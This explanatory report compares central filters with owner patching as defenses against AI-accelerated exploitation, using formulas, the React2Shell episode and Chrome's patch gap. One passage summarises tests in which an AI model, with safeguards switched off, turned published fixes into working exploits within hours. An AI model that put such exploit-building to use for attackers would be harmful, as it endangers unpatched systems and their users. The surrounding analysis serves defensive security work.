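# Chokepoint and endpoint defenses: how fast each can be deployed against AI-enabled threats

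## How chokepoint and endpoint defenses work, and what they race against

A chokepoint defense protects many people or systems once one organisation, or a handful of them, acts. An endpoint defense protects only owners who act themselves, each on their own device, site, building or body. A mail provider's spam filter is a chokepoint defense. When the provider spots a new scam, it updates the filter once, which protects every mailbox behind it, including those of people who have never heard of the scam. Antivirus software that users install themselves is an endpoint defense, because it stops a malicious attachment only on computers where it is installed and running.

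A chokepoint defense needs a control point, which is a place or organisation that the traffic, order, payment, update or request must pass through. For a spam filter, the control point is the email provider's servers. A hosting network is a control point for the websites behind it, and a bank is one for its customers' payments. An attacker who can reach the target another way, such as by text message instead of email, bypasses the filter.

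The distinction between chokepoint and endpoint defenses matters mainly because of speed. AI systems have cut the time and skill needed to prepare some attacks, most measurably in software, and it is harder to get millions of separate owners to act quickly than a few organisations.

Most defenses combine chokepoints and endpoints. The maker of antivirus software sends new detection rules to every copy in use, so a user who installs it once gives the maker a channel it controls. A patch, which corrects faulty software, comes from one vendor, but every owner has to install it. After React2Shell, a flaw in website software, became public in 2025, hosting networks added firewall rules to block requests exploiting it before they reached sites whose owners had not yet updated. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, points out that the defender and the target are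 often different parties. A firm may buy antivirus software from one company and protection against traffic floods from another, while the developers of its software write the patches.

### Four quantities and two formulas

Time to act is how long the responsible party takes to get a defense running. Coverage is the share of possible attacks or targets that pass through the control point, and efficacy is the share of attacks passing through it that the defense stops. The exposure window is the time between when an attack becomes possible and when a given target is protected.

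The exposure window can open long before defenders know there is a flaw to fix. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026) describes a flaw in WinRAR, a file-compression program. Attackers had a working exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw) 110 days before the flaw became public. Organisations then took 137 days on average to fix it, so the average window was 247 days, and owners could not have patched during the first 110.

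For a chokepoint defense that is up and running,

protected share = coverage × efficacy.

The share jumps to that level when the organisation at the control point acts, and stays there until attackers find a way round. Owners who patch one by one produce a curve instead. If half of them have patched after h days, and half of the remainder patch in each further h days, then after t days

protected share = 1 − 2^(−t/h).

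This is exponential patching. It amounts to saying that the same fraction of the remaining owners gets round to it every day.

### A worked example

The value of h can come from Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), a yearly study that draws on data from almost a hundred contributors. According to the report, the median time organisations took to fully resolve a flaw in the catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, was 43 days, up from 32 the year before. In this example, a filter at a control point covers 50% of the targets and stops 90% of the attacks that reach it; both numbers are invented. The example also assumes that the unpatched share falls exponentially, that the filter runs from day 0, and that whether an owner has patched is independent of whether the filter covers that owner.

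The filter immediately protects 0.5 × 0.9 = 45% of targets. Patching alone takes about 37 days to protect that many, when 2^(−t/43) falls to 0.55. On day 7, patching alone leaves 2^(−7/43), or 89%, of targets exposed. Using both defenses reduces that to 0.89 × 0.55, or about 49%.

A measured curve from Qualys, which supplied Verizon with patching records, provides a check on the exponential curve. It shows the share of known exploited flaws still open at set times after CISA listed them. The last column below applies the same invented filter to the measured figures.

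| Days | Formula, patching alone | Formula, with filter | Measured in 2025, patching alone | Measured, with the invented filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 89% exposed | 49% | 68% | 37% |
| 28 | 64% | 35% | 35% | 19% |
| 91 | 23% | 13% | 21% | 11% |
| 182 | 5% | 3% | 13% | 7% |
| 364 | 0.3% | 0.2% | 9% | 5% |

Real patching starts faster than the formula predicts and then nearly stops. The fast start is partly due to what each source counts. Qualys counts each flaw on each machine separately, and owners had closed 12% of these instances before CISA listed the flaw. Verizon's median of 43 days measures the time until an organisation has dealt with a flaw everywhere. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) gives a median of only 9 days from detection to closure for the individual instances that owners eventually closed. Verizon also found that organisations fully fixed only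 26% of the listed flaws in 2025, so the 43-day median presumably covers only that minority and is not a pessimistic figure.

The formula's bigger error is at the end of the curve. The exponential version predicts that almost no instances are still exposed after a year, but the measured share was 9%, or about 47 million instances, and it had changed by only 0.7 percentage points over the preceding 84 days. Some machines have no clear owner, or run old software that people are afraid to change. A filter in front of such machines is more useful than the formula implies, because it may be the only protection they ever get.

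That depends on the filter actually covering them, which is where the independence assumption matters. The general expression for the exposed share is

2^(−t/h) × (1 − efficacy × coverage among the unpatched),

and coverage among the unpatched need not be 50%. A business that pays for professional hosting probably also has staff who install updates, while a forgotten server in a cupboard may have neither. In the extreme case everyone who patches early already sits behind the filter. On day 7 this costs little, because few people have patched: the exposed share is 54% instead of 49%. On day 43 the half who have patched are exactly the half whom the filter covers. Exposure is then 50%, against 28% under independence, and the filter has become redundant.

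The correlation could also run the other way, if owners behind a filter feel safe and put off the update. The filter then covers the owners who need it, and exposure on day 43 could be as low as 5%. But those owners rely on it completely, so one trick that gets past the filter exposes all of them at once.

### Best effort, summed effort, weakest effort

The formulas take everyone's speed as given. Economists have asked what determines how much each party does, and the answer depends on how individual efforts combine. Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) sets out three rules for a public good, which benefits everyone no matter who contributes. The amount available can be the sum of the contributions, the smallest contribution (the weakest link) or the largest (the best shot). Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004) applies these rules to computer security, using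 the example of a city wall. The defense may depend on the total work put into the wall, on the height of its lowest point or, if there are several walls, on the height of the highest one.

How quickly protection arrives depends on the rule. In an example with ten organisations, each takes a random time to act, with a median of 43 days, again on the exponential assumption. If the first to act protects everybody (best shot), the median wait is 4.3 days. If each adds a tenth of the protection, half of it is in place by about day 43. If nobody is safe until the last has acted (weakest link), the median wait is 168 days. Adding more organisations shortens the best-shot wait and lengthens the weakest-link one.

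Writing a patch or a firewall rule is close to a best shot, since one good version will do for everyone. Installing patches across unrelated websites is a sum, because each update mostly protects its own site. Patching inside a single company is closer to the weakest link, since one neglected server can let an intruder into the network. This is one reason a company can take 43 days when a single machine takes 9, because the company has finished only when its slowest machine has. Varian says that mixtures are normal, and *Weak Links, Good Shots* (2007) treats the cases in between Hirshleifer's extremes of weakest link and best shot, which it calls "weaker link" and "better shot". Lohn's review of arguments about cyber conflict includes both ends of the range. An attacker must get through every layer of a defense, which favours the defender, but needs only one success among many targets, which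 favours the attacker.

Incentives complicate this ranking. Hirshleifer showed that, compared with the summed case, people underprovide a public good less under the weakest-link rule and more under the best-shot rule. This is because shirking hurts the shirker too when every link is essential, whereas everyone would like somebody else to contribute when one contribution is enough. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested this with players who moved in turn, and the results strongly confirmed the theory under all three rules. So a chokepoint defense that is quick to switch on can still come late if the organisation at the control point pays for it and other people get most of the benefit.

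Varian shows that weakest-link defense works less well when the parties differ. Let P(x) be the probability that the system holds at effort x, with each extra unit of effort adding less than the one before. Suppose that every party values success at 1 and that party i pays c_i per unit of effort. The best outcome for the group is where P′(x) equals the average of the c_i, but if each party chooses its own effort, they settle where P′(x) equals the highest c_i. A higher P′ means less effort, so the party with the highest cost sets the level for all. That highest cost tends to rise as parties are added, so the system becomes less reliable as it grows. In the summed case, where reliability depends on the parties' total effort, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost makes all the effort and the rest free ride, and the system becomes more reliable as it grows.

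His remedies differ too. Where efforts add up, the remedy can be a fine on whoever could have prevented the failure most cheaply. Where security depends on the weakest link, he finds that strict liability is not enough in general, and that a court or regulator has to set a standard of due care and penalise those who fall below it. Patching deadlines resemble such a standard. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Patch Responsibility Remains Up for Grabs as AI Unearths Decades of Flaws*, India's computer emergency team now expects organisations to patch actively exploited, internet-facing flaws within 12 hours. Under the exponential formula, for 90% of owners to patch within 12 hours, the median owner would have to patch within about 3.6 hours. Andrey Lukashenkov of the security firm Vulners told the magazine that time zones, approval chains and change controls make such a deadline hard to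 meet in large global organisations, and that it may encourage rushed fixes.

Past pressure on owners has done little to speed up patching in the first week. Qualys found that in every year from 2022 to 2025, between 58% and 63% of instances were still open seven days after an organisation detected the flaw, despite new tools and new mandates. Verizon's report suggests that this may be the "speed of light" for patching. Qualys sells tools to automate patching and has an interest in that conclusion, but its data does show that the share stayed roughly flat. Meanwhile, the workload grew. The records behind the data increased from 69 million to 527 million, and the median organisation had 16 listed flaws to patch in 2025, up from 11 the year before, as CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* reports.

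### How quickly a fix becomes an attack

Attackers can use a patch to find the flaw it fixes by comparing the software before and after the change. An attack on a flaw that already has a fix is called an n-day exploit, while a zero-day exploit attacks a flaw the software's makers don't yet know about. The patch gap is the time between when attackers can see a fix and when it is running on users' machines. Chrome has a patch gap even though it updates itself.

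Specialists used to need weeks to turn a patch into a working exploit. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* that the WannaCry worm struck in 2017, 59 days after Microsoft's fix, and that the public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a 2023 flaw in networking equipment, took about two weeks. In a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit.

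Language models began to change this some time ago. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes an early experiment in which an agent built on GPT-4 exploited 87% of a set of publicly known flaws, while GPT-3.5 and commercial vulnerability scanners exploited none. In newer tests of time and cost, Xiao and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave the company's models 18 security fixes to the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript. The models saw the changed code, a severity rating and working copies of the software before and after the fix, but had no internet access. Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, could crash the unpatched version on demand for 14 of the 18 fixes. It turned eight of those crashes into code that took control of the program, the first in just under an hour and all eight in roughly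 12 hours. The next best model did this for two. These fixes reached users in a release a median of 19 days after they appeared in Firefox's public source code.

The second test used 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. Attackers have only its compiled files, not its source code. Mythos Preview crashed the system through 18 of the flaws within six hours. It built complete attacks for eight, raising an ordinary user account to full control, at a total cost of $15,700 in model use. None of the other models completed one. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited, and Mythos Preview produced crashes for 13 of those. The researchers say Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's managed update service, takes about seven days to offer a patch to 90% of the devices in a fleet and forces a restart on day 11.

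Anthropic ran these tests on models it builds and sells, and the conditions favored the attacker in several ways. The Firefox tests targeted only the JavaScript engine, without the browser's other layers of defense. The Windows flaws are useful only to someone who already has access to the machine. The reported times are the fastest of three attempts, and the researchers had switched off the safeguards on their public models. Xiao and colleagues conclude that a lone operator can turn a month's patches into working exploits in an afternoon. That overstates the results, because fewer than half of the patches in either set yielded an exploit. They acknowledge that finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection still take work. Still, eight attacks within hours would be plenty for a criminal who needs one. The tests are good evidence that writing the exploit is no longer reliably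 the slow step.

Evidence from real attacks is much messier. The most quoted number is an average "time to exploit" from Google and Mandiant, which Qualys relays. It was minus one day in 2024 and minus seven in 2025, meaning that on average the first attack came before the fix. The drop is not good evidence of a steady acceleration caused by AI, because the average combines flaws exploited before disclosure (zero-days) with flaws exploited afterwards. In Qualys' own set of 52 well-documented flaws, attackers had exploited 26 before disclosure, one of them 182 days before. A single flaw like that is enough to pull the average of 26 flaws below zero, even if attackers took a full week after disclosure to exploit each of the other 25. Zero-days also don't measure how fast anyone can turn a patch into an attack, since there was no patch. The sample is not random either. It contains only flaws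 that attackers exploited and whose history researchers could reconstruct, and Qualys concedes that this may favour high-profile ones.

Security Boulevard's *The Remediation Paradox* (2026) draws a different lesson from the negative average, that detecting intrusions now matters more than patching quickly. That seems right for the zero-day half of the sample, but it does not follow for flaws that attackers exploit only after a fix is out.

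Other estimates of the time to exploitation are shorter and less reliable. Help Net Security's *The exploit gap is closing* cites the Zero Day Clock, a tracker that puts the average under 20 hours, but also links to a post on why the figure "might not be as relevant". Infosecurity Magazine reports that Bayer's security chief told the Infosecurity Europe conference that technology vendors had given him a figure of six hours and 40 minutes from patch to first exploitation. That figure is secondhand and comes from companies with something to sell. In the same article, Michael Price of the security firm VulnCheck says that typically only a small number of flaws are exploited within 24 hours of publication. In Axios's *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook*, the research lead at the security firm Dream describes a specific case in which his team watched an attacker build a working exploit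 nine hours after disclosure and aim it at government customers.

None of these separates the effect of AI from everything else that has changed. Verizon did look at how attackers use AI, in data ending in November 2025, and found that it mostly helped them with well-known techniques. Less than 2.5% of the AI-assisted malware involved techniques with one or no known earlier example. Those data predate the models in Anthropic's tests, so they don't show what attackers have done since. The same report found that 31% of breaches began with an exploited flaw, more than began any other way. Tod Beardsley of runZero, another security vendor, points out that perfect patching would not have prevented the other 69%.

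With a median patching time of 43 days, 61% of owners would have patched before an attack that took as long as WannaCry, 20% before one that took two weeks, and 0.6% before one that took nine hours. The hypothetical filter from the worked example would protect 45% in all three cases, provided that the organisation running it switched it on within nine hours.

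## React2Shell, 2025: firewall rules at hosting networks against updates by site owners

React2Shell is a real case to compare with the hypothetical filter, because hosting networks and site owners defended against the same flaw in the same weeks. The networks had firewall rules running before the flaw became public on 3 December 2025. Site owners could not start updating until the patch came out that day, and attackers were trying to exploit the flaw within hours.

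### A flaw inside other people's software

React is a free software library, originally from Meta, for building website interfaces. One of its features, React Server Components, runs part of a page's code on the website's server instead of in the visitor's browser. The browser and server send each other structured data, and the server rebuilt the data it received without checking it properly. An attacker could make the server run their code by sending one specially made request, without logging in, according to Microsoft's *Defending against the CVE-2025-55182 (React2Shell) vulnerability in React Server Components* (2025). The flaw has the maximum severity score of 10. An intruder who can run code on a web server can usually read its data and passwords, and may be able to move on to other machines.

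So many sites had the flaw because the faulty component came bundled with frameworks, the ready-made foundations on which developers build sites, and most owners never chose it. CERT-EU, the EU institutions' computer emergency team, lists Next.js, Waku, the Redwood SDK and several others as affected. The advisory from React (2025) warned that an application could be vulnerable even if it never used the function attackers targeted. *Critical Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in React Server Components (CVE-2025-55182)*, from the Bangladeshi government's response team, BGD e-GOV CIRT, told owners to suspect any application generated from a standard starter template. Sites whose React code runs only in the browser were not affected.

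*React2Shell Exploited in the Wild*, from Particle News, reports that Censys, which scans the internet, counted about 2.15 million potentially affected instances. The number that were actually vulnerable may be lower, since counts of exposed software often include machines that run a safe version.

### From the report to the first attacks

- **29 November 2025.** Lachlan Davidson, a security researcher, reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. Vercel, the hosting company that maintains Next.js, began contacting the big cloud providers within hours, according to CyberScoop's *Inside Vercel’s sleep-deprived race to contain React2Shell*.
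- **30 November to 1 December.** Meta's researchers confirmed the flaw. The React team then wrote a fix and worked with hosting providers to test it and prepare temporary protections.
- **2 December.** Cloudflare, whose network sits in front of millions of sites, switched on a rule that blocked the attack. Cloudflare's *WAF Release* (2025) shows that the company relabelled the rule with the flaw's identifier a day later. ("WAF" stands for web application firewall.)
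- **3 December.** React published the fix and disclosed the flaw. Cloudflare saw attempts to exploit it within hours. So did Amazon's cloud business, AWS, which attributed some of them to two hacking groups, Earth Lamia and Jackpot Panda.
- **5 December.** Attack traffic reached a research sensor in India for the first time. On the same day Cloudflare had an outage, which Verma (2025), in *Critical Web Vulnerability ‘React2Shell’ Now Actively Exploited, 77,000+ Servers Still Exposed*, traces to an emergency firewall update for this flaw.
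- **8 to 11 December.** Researchers studying the patched code had found two more flaws, one that could freeze a server and one that could leak source code. A second notice from React (2025) shows the same sequence as before: the team told hosts on 8 December, the hosts had protections running on 10 December, and the patches followed on 11 December.
- **12 December.** The patching deadline that CISA had set for US federal agencies fell on this day. It had originally been late December.

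Cloudflare's rule was running three days after the report, and the patch came out a day later. Sites behind that rule were protected before attackers knew of the flaw, unless someone had found it before Davidson did. The Indian researchers saw no attack traffic before 5 December, which is mild evidence that nobody had.

The early start depended on a few people knowing each other. Talha Tariq, Vercel's technology chief, told CyberScoop that he had relied on personal relationships with security leaders at Google, Microsoft, Amazon and elsewhere, and that the industry needed a more sustainable method. Vercel's *Our $1 million hacker challenge for React2Shell* also lists Netlify, Fastly and Deno among the companies Vercel told in advance. Each extra company told makes a leak more likely, so the group has to stay small, and companies outside it learned of the flaw at the same time as attackers.

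### Who had a filter by default

Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* says the company set the rule to block by default for both free and paying customers. Applications hosted on Workers, Cloudflare's computing platform, needed no rule because Workers does not let that kind of attack run. Vercel's firewall protected every site hosted on Vercel.

Vercel says that every major platform provider had protections in place before disclosure, but they were not necessarily switched on for every customer. The Bangladeshi advisory told owners who could not patch at once to enable a firewall with an emergency rule, or confirm they had one, and to route their traffic through it. These owners had to make sure each site was behind a firewall themselves, which is easier than rebuilding an application but still requires someone to read the advisory.

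Servers that answer the internet directly had no filter, and neither did some devices that few people think of as websites. Cloudflare saw attackers probe equipment that gives staff remote access to company networks. The administration pages on this equipment may contain React components. For the flaw that could freeze a server, Cloudflare lists a rule only for paying customers.

Cloudflare and Vercel do not say what share of vulnerable sites sat behind their filters. The only figure available for coverage is Cloudflare's statement that it sees roughly a fifth of the web. That figure is weak evidence because sites built with React may not be spread across hosting networks in the same way as other sites.

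Owners who patched had to update the software, rebuild the application and deploy it. Vercel tried to speed this up with dashboard warnings for its customers, a command that upgrades an application, and automatically prepared code changes. Owners who had finished by 4 December had to patch again a week later for the two further flaws, while the hosting companies updated their firewall rules. One of the new patches was incomplete and had to be corrected.

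### How well the filters held

Cloudflare and Vercel counted only the requests that their filters recognised. Cloudflare recorded 582 million hits on its React2Shell rules between 3 and 11 December. Vercel blocked over 6 million attempts against sites running vulnerable versions of Next.js, including 2.3 million in one day.

Neither number is good evidence of how well the filters worked, because a filter can't count attacks it doesn't recognise. Cloudflare's number also includes a lot of testing. Several of the ten most common tools in its data identify themselves as security scanners or as companies' own security teams. Cloudflare's stated average of 3.49 million hits an hour also doesn't match its total, which works out to about 2.8 million an hour over the stated period.

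The filters needed repairs. Cloudflare added a second rule to catch requests that evaded the first. Vercel offered $50,000 for each distinct way past its firewall, and 116 researchers sent in 156 reports. Vercel validated 38, paid $1 million for 20 distinct techniques, and changed its firewall 20 times in the 48 hours after the programme opened. Most of the techniques Vercel describes disguised the malicious request so that the firewall's pattern matching missed it. The average time to close a gap fell from two hours to thirty minutes. Vercel also improved other providers' filters by sharing the techniques with them.

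Paid researchers found these 20 gaps, and it is unknown how many of them attackers found too. Vercel has a way to detect attacks that got past the firewall. It added a second protection inside the running application, which blocks code that arrives through this flaw from running and raises an alarm each time it does so. Vercel calls the firewall "extraordinarily effective" on the basis of these alarms, but it does not publish how many there were. The second protection covered 96% of Vercel's traffic by 19 December, and Vercel does not say how much it covered in the first days.

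Evidence from outside the hosting companies supports the claim for the first week. Baines's *React2Shell and What Our Canaries See* describes traffic that reached decoy systems run by the security firm VulnCheck up to 8 December, when attackers were using simple techniques that were easy to detect. Over the following weeks, GreyNoise, another firm with sensors across the internet, saw attackers experiment and refine their methods, according to Decipher's *React2Shell Attacks Continue to Build* (2026). A filter that stopped nearly everything in the first week could have been missing more by January.

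The most careful independent measurement comes from an Indian government research institute. Singh, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *Internet-Scale Measurement of React2Shell Exploitation Using an Active Network Telescope*, monitored two blocks of unused internet addresses. Traffic to such addresses is mostly scanning, because no one has a legitimate reason to contact them. An ordinary network telescope records only the initial connection request, but this one replied, so the scanners went on to send the attack itself. The researchers counted a request as React2Shell only if it contained three specific markers.

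The larger block, which contains 511 addresses, received an average of 35,195 attack connections a day in December, or about 69 per address. They came from 735 source addresses over the month and peaked at 88,197 on 19 December. Attackers would very likely have found any unpatched server they could reach directly.

The study's limits affect the comparison of the two defenses. The two blocks contain only 511 and 124 addresses, and a single scanner in the Netherlands made 169,301 connections to the larger one, roughly a sixth of the total. The fixed set of markers could miss heavily disguised requests, the kind most likely to get past a firewall. The telescope also records attempts on addresses with nothing to break into, so it cannot show who had patched or been breached.

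Its starting date is also late. Cloudflare found that the earliest attackers built lists of targets by searching public databases of internet equipment, and those lists would not include unused addresses. CrowdSec, which also runs a sensor network, saw attacks about 12 hours before the first vulnerability scanner it detected on 5 December.

Another possible control point is the small set of servers named inside the attackers' requests. The scanners in the study came from many networks, but 62.6% of the traffic that named a server pointed to the Netherlands. Singh and colleagues suggest that acting against these servers may work better than chasing scanners. GreyNoise found that AWS alone was the source of over a third of the attack traffic it saw, so Amazon was in a position to help by stopping attacks from its own network as well as by protecting the sites it hosts. Attackers can rent new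 servers, though, so the effect might not last.

### How many servers stayed open, and how many organisations were breached

The first widely reported count of unpatched servers, 77,000 internet addresses, appears in ThaiCERT's *“React2Shell” Vulnerability Actively Exploited; Over 77,000 Servers at Risk Worldwide* (2025). Shadowserver, a non-profit that scans the internet for vulnerable machines, reported over 165,000 addresses and 644,000 domains as of 8 December. Cybersecurity News attributes the jump to better scanning rather than a growing problem.

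The best figure for the pace of patching comes from the cloud security firm Wiz, which found that about half of the exposed systems it knew to be vulnerable were still unpatched, according to Briefly's *Half of exposed React servers remain unpatched amid attacks*. On 12 December, ThaiCERT's *React2Shell Vulnerability Crisis Escalates* (2025) also put the unpatched share at over half, apparently of Shadowserver's total. The two figures may not be independent, and Wiz presumably has the clearest view of its own customers, who probably patch faster than most.

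If half were still open nine days after disclosure, the median patching time was about nine days. That is much faster than Verizon's 43 days for whole organisations, and it matches the nine-day median for single instances. Publicity seems to have sped up patching, but owners were still slow compared with the attackers. With a nine-day median, 7% of owners have patched after one day, and it takes almost three days to reach the 20% that Cloudflare might have covered before disclosure.

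These counts cover only the first nine days. In Qualys's 2025 data, 35% of instances of known exploited flaws were still open after 28 days, which is a rough guide to what came next. GreyNoise was still recording 300,000 to 400,000 attack sessions a day in January 2026, down from a peak above 430,000 in late December. Because scanning takes little effort, this is only weak evidence that many targets remained.

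Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had confirmed more than 30 breached organisations by 6 December, more than 50 by 12 December and more than 60 by mid-December. It counted only organisations whose breach it could confirm, and many small sites would never notice an intruder or call in an investigator. The true number is surely higher, possibly much higher, so dividing 60 by the 165,000 addresses would not give a meaningful breach rate.

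It is also unknown how many of the 60 were behind a filter, which would be the most useful number for comparing the two defenses. If nearly all of them ran unfiltered servers, that would strongly support the vendors' claims. The evidence does support the claims that the filters were in place earlier, stopped the simple attacks that dominated the first week, and needed constant attention from skilled staff. I put the most weight on the timing, because Cloudflare's dated change log is hard to fake and does not depend on counting attacks.

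### Does architecture matter more than patching speed?

In May 2026, after testing Mythos Preview on its own code, Cloudflare reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that some security teams now aim to have a patch running within two hours of a flaw's publication. The company thinks much of this effort will be wasted. If the tests that check whether a change breaks anything take a day, a team can meet the two-hour target only by skipping them, and the bugs that slip through tend to be worse than the original flaw. When Cloudflare let the model write patches, a few fixed the flaw but quietly broke something else.

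Cloudflare would rather make the time between disclosure and patching matter less. It recommends filters in front of the application to stop attacks before they reach the flaw, and isolation inside it to keep an intruder in one part from reaching the others. It also wants organisations to be able to release a fix everywhere the code runs at the same time, without waiting for each team to install it.

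Cloudflare sells such filters, and says in the post that its products apply these principles for customers. A follow-up in June by Cloudflare (2026) describes an architecture built "almost entirely" from those products. The company's target is to have a rule live within 12 hours of the first working example of an attack, and a new rule reaches its whole network in under 30 seconds. Cloudflare now considers 12 hours too slow. It expects attackers' models to probe a firewall, learn what it blocks and rewrite the attack until it passes. In response, it uses machine learning to score every request by its resemblance to past attacks, which could catch a new attack before anyone has written a rule for it. The follow-up gives no figures for how often that works.

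Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, replied that most teams still take weeks to patch and must get faster. The two positions conflict less than they seem to. A test suite that takes a day is a good reason to reject a two-hour target, but not a one-week target, and the typical organisation in Verizon's data takes much longer than a week. Cloudflare's third recommendation, releasing a fix everywhere at once, is a way of patching faster. Cloudflare also says in its threat brief on React2Shell that filtering at the network is no substitute for fixing the software.

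Security Boulevard's *Breaking the Patch Sound Barrier Part 2* (2026) agrees with Cloudflare and calls the advice to "just patch faster" polarising. Google's position has moved towards automation. Its *Combating AI-driven threats* (2026) says that manual patching is no longer sustainable against attackers who can find thousands of flaws in minutes. Google still wants faster patching, but concedes that urging people to hurry won't achieve it.

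The disagreement is over where to put effort next. Cloudflare is probably right that filters and isolation add more for a company that already patches within days. The owner of a server with no filter and a backlog of updates would benefit from either a filter or patching, and a filter is likely to be quicker.

### A filter plus a patch, in a model of layered defense

A simple model can test how much the two defenses add to each other. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, asks what happens when AI lets attackers make huge numbers of attempts that really differ from one another. If each of n defenses fails with probability p, and attackers make N independent attempts, the probability that at least one attempt gets through everything is

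L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)^N.

For small probabilities, an attacker needs about L/pⁿ attempts. This number grows exponentially with the number of defenses, so a few more defenses can offset a very large increase in attacks. When the defenses differ in strength, the product of their failure probabilities replaces pⁿ.

Suppose that a filter misses 1% of independent attempts (an invented figure) and that half of sites are unpatched, as with React2Shell after nine days. The formula treats attempts as independent for every defense. That is reasonable for a filter but wrong for a patch, because a site that is unpatched on the first attempt is still unpatched on the hundredth. The last column below corrects for this by multiplying the filter's chance of failing at least once by the share of unpatched sites.

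| Independent attempts | Filter alone | Patch alone | Both, Lohn's formula | Both, corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% breached | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 10% | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| 100 | 63% | 50% | 39% | 32% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 50% | 99% | 50% |

The filter and the patch together protect better than either alone, until attempts become so numerous that the filter is certain to fail and only the patch still works. Lohn notes that two defenses with failure probabilities of 0 and 1 fail with an average probability of 0.5, yet together they stop every attack. A patch has a failure probability of 0 against its own flaw where the owner has installed it, and 1 where the owner has not.

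Each telescope address received about 69 attempts a day in December 2025, or some 2,000 in a month. Most were probably near copies, and a filter that stops one copy stops them all. If they had been independent, that many attempts would have defeated the filter in the table many times over. Cloudflare made much the same point about AI in its June post. It wrote that thousands of variations on one attack usually share a signature that a single rule can catch, and that the real danger is an attacker who adapts.

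In Lohn's version of the model for attackers who adapt, an attacker who has beaten a defense does not have to beat it again. Getting through then takes an average of n(1 − p)/p failed attempts, and each attempt gives the defender a chance to notice. In his example, 15 defenses that take about 20 attempts each, with a 5% chance of detection per attempt, hold off 100,000 such attackers with less than a 5% chance of any breach. With only two defenses of that strength, each attacker has about a 14% chance of getting through unnoticed, so a breach is practically certain with far fewer than 100,000 attackers. A website with a firewall and a half-finished patching programme is much closer to having two defenses than 15.

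Lohn notes that his model leaves out the benefit to everyone else when a defender repairs a defense after catching one attacker. For a hosting network this is most of the benefit, since each of Vercel's 20 changes protected all its customers against the next person to try the same technique.

Patching speed matters again once the risk of a breach accumulates over time. Suppose an unpatched site behind a filter has a 0.1% chance each day that an attack gets past the filter, again an invented number. If the owner never patches, the chance of a breach within a year is 31%. If owners patch at a constant rate with a median of 43 days, the chance that the attack comes before the patch is 5.8%. With a median of seven days, it is 1.0%.

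If the first attack arrives a day after disclosure, 98% of sites without a filter are still vulnerable when the median time to patch is 43 days, and 91% when it is seven. Shortening the median from six weeks to one therefore barely reduces the risk for these sites, but it cuts the risk about sixfold for sites behind a filter. A team without a filter has to patch within hours to benefit, which is presumably the reason for two-hour targets. With a filter, a one-week target is good enough for most flaws and leaves time for testing.

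The combined figures are too optimistic because they are based on a constant patching rate, and some sites never patch. Those sites stay at 31% a year, however good the other sites' average is.

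## Chrome: automatic updates and the wait for a restart

Some site owners never install patches. Google's Chrome browser does most of this work for its users. Since 2008 it has downloaded updates in the background and applied them at the next restart. A single release can therefore protect a large share of web users. Computer Weekly's *Google speeds up security update frequency for Chrome* put Chrome at just under 63% of installed browsers in 2023.

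Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026), written by the Chrome security team, divides the life of a flaw into five steps: someone finds it, Google triages it (confirms it is real, rates its severity and assigns it to a developer), the developer fixes it, Google releases a new version, and the user's copy of Chrome restarts to apply the update. Google controls triage, fixing and release, but outside researchers and sometimes attackers also find flaws. The user, or the company that manages the user's computer, controls the restart. So Chrome's updates work as a chokepoint defense until the restart, which is still an endpoint defense.

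### Two flaws reported on the same day

On 7 October 2026 Xinyang Ge, a researcher at Anthropic, reported two critical flaws in Chrome, found with help from the company's Claude model. One was in the code that handles files and the other in the graphics code. Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026), the notes for the release of 27 October, lists the fix for the file-handling flaw, 20 days after the report. The fix for the graphics flaw is in the notes for 17 November, 41 days after the report. Google doesn't say in the notes why the graphics fix came later. It may have been harder to write, or Google may have held it for the next numbered version of Chrome.

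Google's notes for 8 September and 6 October together list 19 critical flaws with known dates. The median time from report to release was 22 days, and the range was 6 to 83. The Chrome security team says triage, fixing, testing and release take one to two days. That presumably describes an urgent fix without delays, because none of the 19 fixes was released that quickly.

A slow fix does little harm while nobody else knows about the flaw. The risk rises once outsiders can see the fix, and for Chrome that happens before the release.

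### Why a public fix is a hint

Chrome is based on Chromium, an open-source project, so anyone can read its code. Google's *An update on Chrome security updates* (2023) explains that a developer first adds a fix to this public code. Users of Chrome's test versions, Canary and Beta, receive the fix early and can report any crashes it causes to Google. Engineers then verify the fix and copy it into the code branch for the current version, where it waits for the next release.

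Attackers can therefore study the changed lines before ordinary users have the fix. Google restricts access to its bug reports until most users have the fix, and for longer if the flaw is in a library that other projects haven't fixed yet. But Google can't hide the change, because the code is public. Anthropic's tests on Firefox, which is also open source, started from this kind of change.

Google defines the patch gap as the time between adding a fix to the public code and shipping it in a release. That definition leaves out the wait for a restart, so Google's figures understate how long users are exposed. The gap averaged 35 days before Chrome 77 and fell to about 15 days once Google began shipping an update every two weeks. In 2023, starting with Chrome 116, Google moved to weekly updates, which it said would deliver fixes 3.5 days sooner on average.

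The 3.5 days follow from simple arithmetic. A fix that is ready at a random moment waits, on average, half the interval between releases:

average patch gap = time to verify and copy the fix + release interval / 2.

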